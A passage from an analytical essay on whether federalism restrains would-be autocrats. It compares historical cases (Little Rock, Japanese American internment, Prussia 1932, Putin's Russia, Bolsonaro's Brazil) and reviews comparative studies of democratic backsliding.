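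*Boundary Control* (Gibson 2005) explains how such governments last by comparing the Mexican state of Oaxaca with the Argentine province of Santiago del Estero. Local rulers try to keep conflicts local, where they are stronger, while their opponents look for national allies. National politicians often leave the rulers alone because the rulers deliver votes and legislators. In Santiago del Estero, Carlos Juárez and his circle had dominated politics since 1949. Then two young women were murdered. The killings were linked to members of the provincial elite and drew national attention, and in 2004 Argentina's president removed the governor, Juárez's wife. In later work, Gibson finds the same tactics in the late nineteenth-century American South.

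Little Rock fits this account. In September 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School, although a federal court had approved the school's integration plan. After a judge ordered him to stop, he withdrew the troops and left the students to face a mob. By then television and newspapers had made the dispute national. President Eisenhower federalized the Guard and sent about 1,000 paratroopers to escort the students inside.

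Faubus lost control of the Guard in a day, but he still had power over the schools, and he closed the city's high schools for the entire next school year. Across the former Confederacy, about 98 percent of Black children were still in segregated schools in 1964, ten years after the Supreme Court declared segregation unconstitutional. Desegregation went much faster once Congress let federal agencies withhold funding from segregated schools and then greatly increased that funding.

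Eisenhower and later Congresses defended liberty with federalization and conditions on grants, two of the tools that states resisted in 2025. A rule that let governors veto every federalization would have left Faubus in command of the Arkansas National Guard. Legal authority is a better way to distinguish the cases, because Eisenhower was enforcing court orders and acted under the Insurrection Act, whereas the courts found that no statute authorized Trump's federalization in Los Angeles.

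### Japanese American internment

In February 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt authorized the army to remove people from military areas. The army used that authority to force about 120,000 Japanese Americans, two-thirds of them citizens, out of their homes on the West Coast. California's attorney general, Earl Warren, campaigned for removal. He had county officials map the land that Japanese Americans occupied and presented the maps to a congressional committee. California could have objected, offered its lawyers or at least withheld its help, but its officials wanted the policy and used their control of local records to make it easier to carry out.

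Inland governors made the 1942 removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast harsher. Federal officials had hoped that many families could resettle freely, but at a meeting in Salt Lake City that April, nearly all the governors refused to accept them except under guard. Ralph Carr of Colorado was the exception. Almost 5,000 people had moved inland before the army banned voluntary departures, and more of them went to Colorado than to any other state. Carr gave them refuge but could not free anyone from a camp. He narrowly lost a Senate race that November.

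During World War II, federal authorities interned fewer than 2,000 of the roughly 150,000 residents of Japanese descent in Hawaii, then a territory without an elected governor. The army commander there resisted mass removal, largely because the islands' economy could not run without their labor. That need protected them better than any state government protected Japanese Americans on the mainland.

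### The takeover of Prussia

Prussia had about three-fifths of Germany's population. A coalition led by the Social Democrats had governed it for most of the 1920s, but lost its majority in April 1932 and stayed on as a caretaker because no other coalition could form. On 20 July Chancellor Franz von Papen used an emergency decree from President Paul von Hindenburg to dismiss the Prussian ministers and take charge of the state himself. He claimed Prussia could no longer keep order, citing street fighting near Hamburg that had killed 18 people. The army briefly arrested Berlin's police chiefs.

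The ministers protested and sued, but they did not order their police to resist. Weiß (2012) writes in *Der vergessene Putsch* that the republic's defenders yielded without a fight. Resistance would have pitted the police against the army, and a general strike looked hopeless with some six million people out of work. Historians still disagree about whether resistance could have succeeded.

The constitutional court in Leipzig refused to suspend the decree while it considered the case, and ruled on 25 October, 97 days after the takeover. Schmitt, a lawyer for the national government, had told the judges in his closing statement, *Prussia contra Reich*, that the question of who represented Prussia was highly political. The judges found that Prussia had not violated its duties and that its ministers could still represent it in the upper house of parliament, but that Hindenburg could give most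 of the ministers' powers to Papen for the sake of order. Ochmański (2019) treats the case as a symbol of the crisis of constitutional democracy in *18 brumaire'a Republiki Weimarskiej*.

Prussia's ministers had won the right to represent their state, but they no longer commanded its police. When Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his ally Hermann Göring took over the police and added about 50,000 auxiliaries, mostly from Nazi paramilitary groups. An independent Prussia would have been an obstacle to Hitler, though perhaps not for long, since the Nazis were already the largest party in its legislature.

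Papen removed a democratic state government using a power similar to the one Argentina's president used in 2004 to remove an authoritarian government in Santiago del Estero. A constitution that gives the national government this power therefore puts democratic state governments at risk, but withholding it could leave authoritarian ones in place.

### The weakening of Russia's regions

In the 1990s Russia's regions had considerable autonomy. Most governors were elected, they sat in the upper house of parliament, and many kept revenue and enforced laws that contradicted federal ones. Vladimir Putin, who became president in 2000, put the 89 regions under seven envoys, gained the power to dismiss governors, and removed them from the upper house. The upper house first rejected their removal, then accepted it in return for a slower transition. After terrorists seized a school in Beslan in September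 2004, Putin proposed to end the direct election of governors, and parliament agreed within three months.

Russia's governors barely resisted the loss of regional autonomy. Those from oil regions, poor regions and ethnic republics wanted different things, and each could hope to make a private deal with Moscow and keep the job. Few could claim to be defending democracy, since some controlled the local press and elections. Putin also had a reasonable argument, because some regional laws violated the constitution and needed correcting. The governors' political machines later delivered votes for his party. Putin took control of national television and big business in the same years, so it's impossible to say how much the loss of regional autonomy contributed to autocracy.

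### Brazilian governors under Bolsonaro

Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president from 2019 to 2023, faced much stronger states. They ran hospitals and schools, commanded their own police, and raised more of their own revenue than regional governments elsewhere in Latin America. Kaufman and colleagues count 13 of the 27 governors elected in 2018 as his allies, 8 as opponents and 6 as unaffiliated. Several allies soon broke with him, including João Doria of São Paulo, the richest state, who wanted to be president himself.

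When Covid-19 arrived, most of Brazil's governors imposed restrictions that President Bolsonaro opposed, and the Supreme Court confirmed that they had the power to do so. São Paulo's public research institute produced a vaccine that he had disparaged, and the state gave the country's first dose in January 2021. That year, 25 governors pledged to keep the state police within the law, while many officers were joining rallies for the president.

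After Bolsonaro narrowly lost the 2022 election, most of the governors allied with him quickly accepted the result. National institutions were the main defense, though. The courts ran and ratified the election, and the armed forces declined to intervene. Kaufman and colleagues argue that federalism helped indirectly, because parties with local roots kept Bolsonaro from assembling the majority he would have needed to capture the courts. But when a mob stormed government buildings in Brasília in January 2023, the local police failed to stop it, and the Supreme Court suspended the capital's governor.

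### From cases to a general rule

The Arkansas case shows that federalism does not always protect liberty, and the Brazilian case suggests that it sometimes does. The seven cases cannot show how often it does, because they are famous for a confrontation or the conspicuous lack of one. A president who drops a plan because he expects governors to resist leaves no episode to study, so a list of confrontations may understate how much states restrain national governments. The list also omits states' quiet cooperation in abuses, which would make it overstate that restraint.

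Kaufman and colleagues studied all 105 countries that met their definition of a democracy between 1974 and 2021, rather than selecting cases. They looked for "backsliding," in which elected leaders gradually dismantle democratic institutions.

| | Federal | Unitary |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies studied | 18 | 87 |
| Experienced backsliding | 4 (22%) | 17 (20%) |
| Of those, fell into autocracy | 2 (50%) | 9 (53%) |

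The differences are not statistically significant. Backsliding was somewhat faster and more severe in the federal countries, but those differences were not significant either. But with only 18 federations, the study could easily miss a real effect. Treating those 18 as a sample gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 48 percent for their rate of backsliding, which is compatible with federalism helping a great deal or doing considerable harm.

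The four federal countries that experienced democratic backsliding were the United States, Brazil, Venezuela and India. Kaufman and colleagues argue that federalism restrains a would-be autocrat only when states control important functions, such as police, courts and elections, and when the opposition or independent members of the ruling party govern enough of those states. In Venezuela, opposition governors ran for president against Hugo Chávez and his successor, but they had no courts under their control and were no match for the National Guard. In India, Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party and its partners governed 21 of 29 states by 2018.

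In the United States in 2020, both conditions held. States ran the presidential election, and Republicans fully controlled only 22 of them, which had 219 electoral votes, short of the 270 needed to win. Trump and his allies lost 61 of 62 lawsuits over the result, most of them in state courts. Georgia's Republican secretary of state refused Trump's request to "find" 11,780 votes. This is good evidence about elections, where the states had the ballots, but weaker evidence about a dispute in which the president wants something that a private company holds.

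The explanation is plausible, but four countries are too few to establish it. Both conditions were present in the United States and Brazil and largely absent in Venezuela and India, so the comparison can't show whether either condition alone would have been enough.

*The Subnational Roots of Democratic Stability* (Michel 2024) offers evidence on the second condition from regional election results in 84 democracies between 1990 and 2021. Oversight of the national executive increased after the opposition gained regional offices, and executives violated the constitution less when the opposition held more regional governments. The results also held in unitary countries, where regions usually have less legal power. The increase in oversight came from legislatures, not courts.

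Michel compared opposition parties in 18 Latin American countries that had barely won a governorship with those that had barely lost one. Because luck largely decides such close races, the two groups should otherwise be similar. The winners' share of the vote in the next national legislative election was 12 to 17 percentage points higher. Governors get budgets, jobs to fill and public attention, which help their party compete. The pattern may not hold in the United States, where the two main parties are already well established. If it does, the governorships Democrats won in 2026 could restrain a president partly by helping the party win seats in Congress.

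State offices can also serve people who want to weaken democracy. *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grumbach 2022) scored American states on 51 indicators of electoral democracy from 2000 to 2018, including access to voting and the fairness of district maps. Republican control of a state government was followed by a marked decline in the state's score, while polarization and close party competition made little difference. The size of the decline depends partly on how much weight the index gives to district maps, but the finding suggests that the same elections can strengthen a national opposition and worsen democracy in some states.

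All these studies draw mainly on countries where the national government still obeyed some rules. *Can Federalism Protect Subnational Liberal Democracy from Central Authoritarianism?* argues that nobody can predict from theory alone how regional democracy will fare once the national government turns authoritarian, because such governments tend to punish regions that resist. Prussia did not regain its government, even though it had the people, the police and a partly favorable court ruling.
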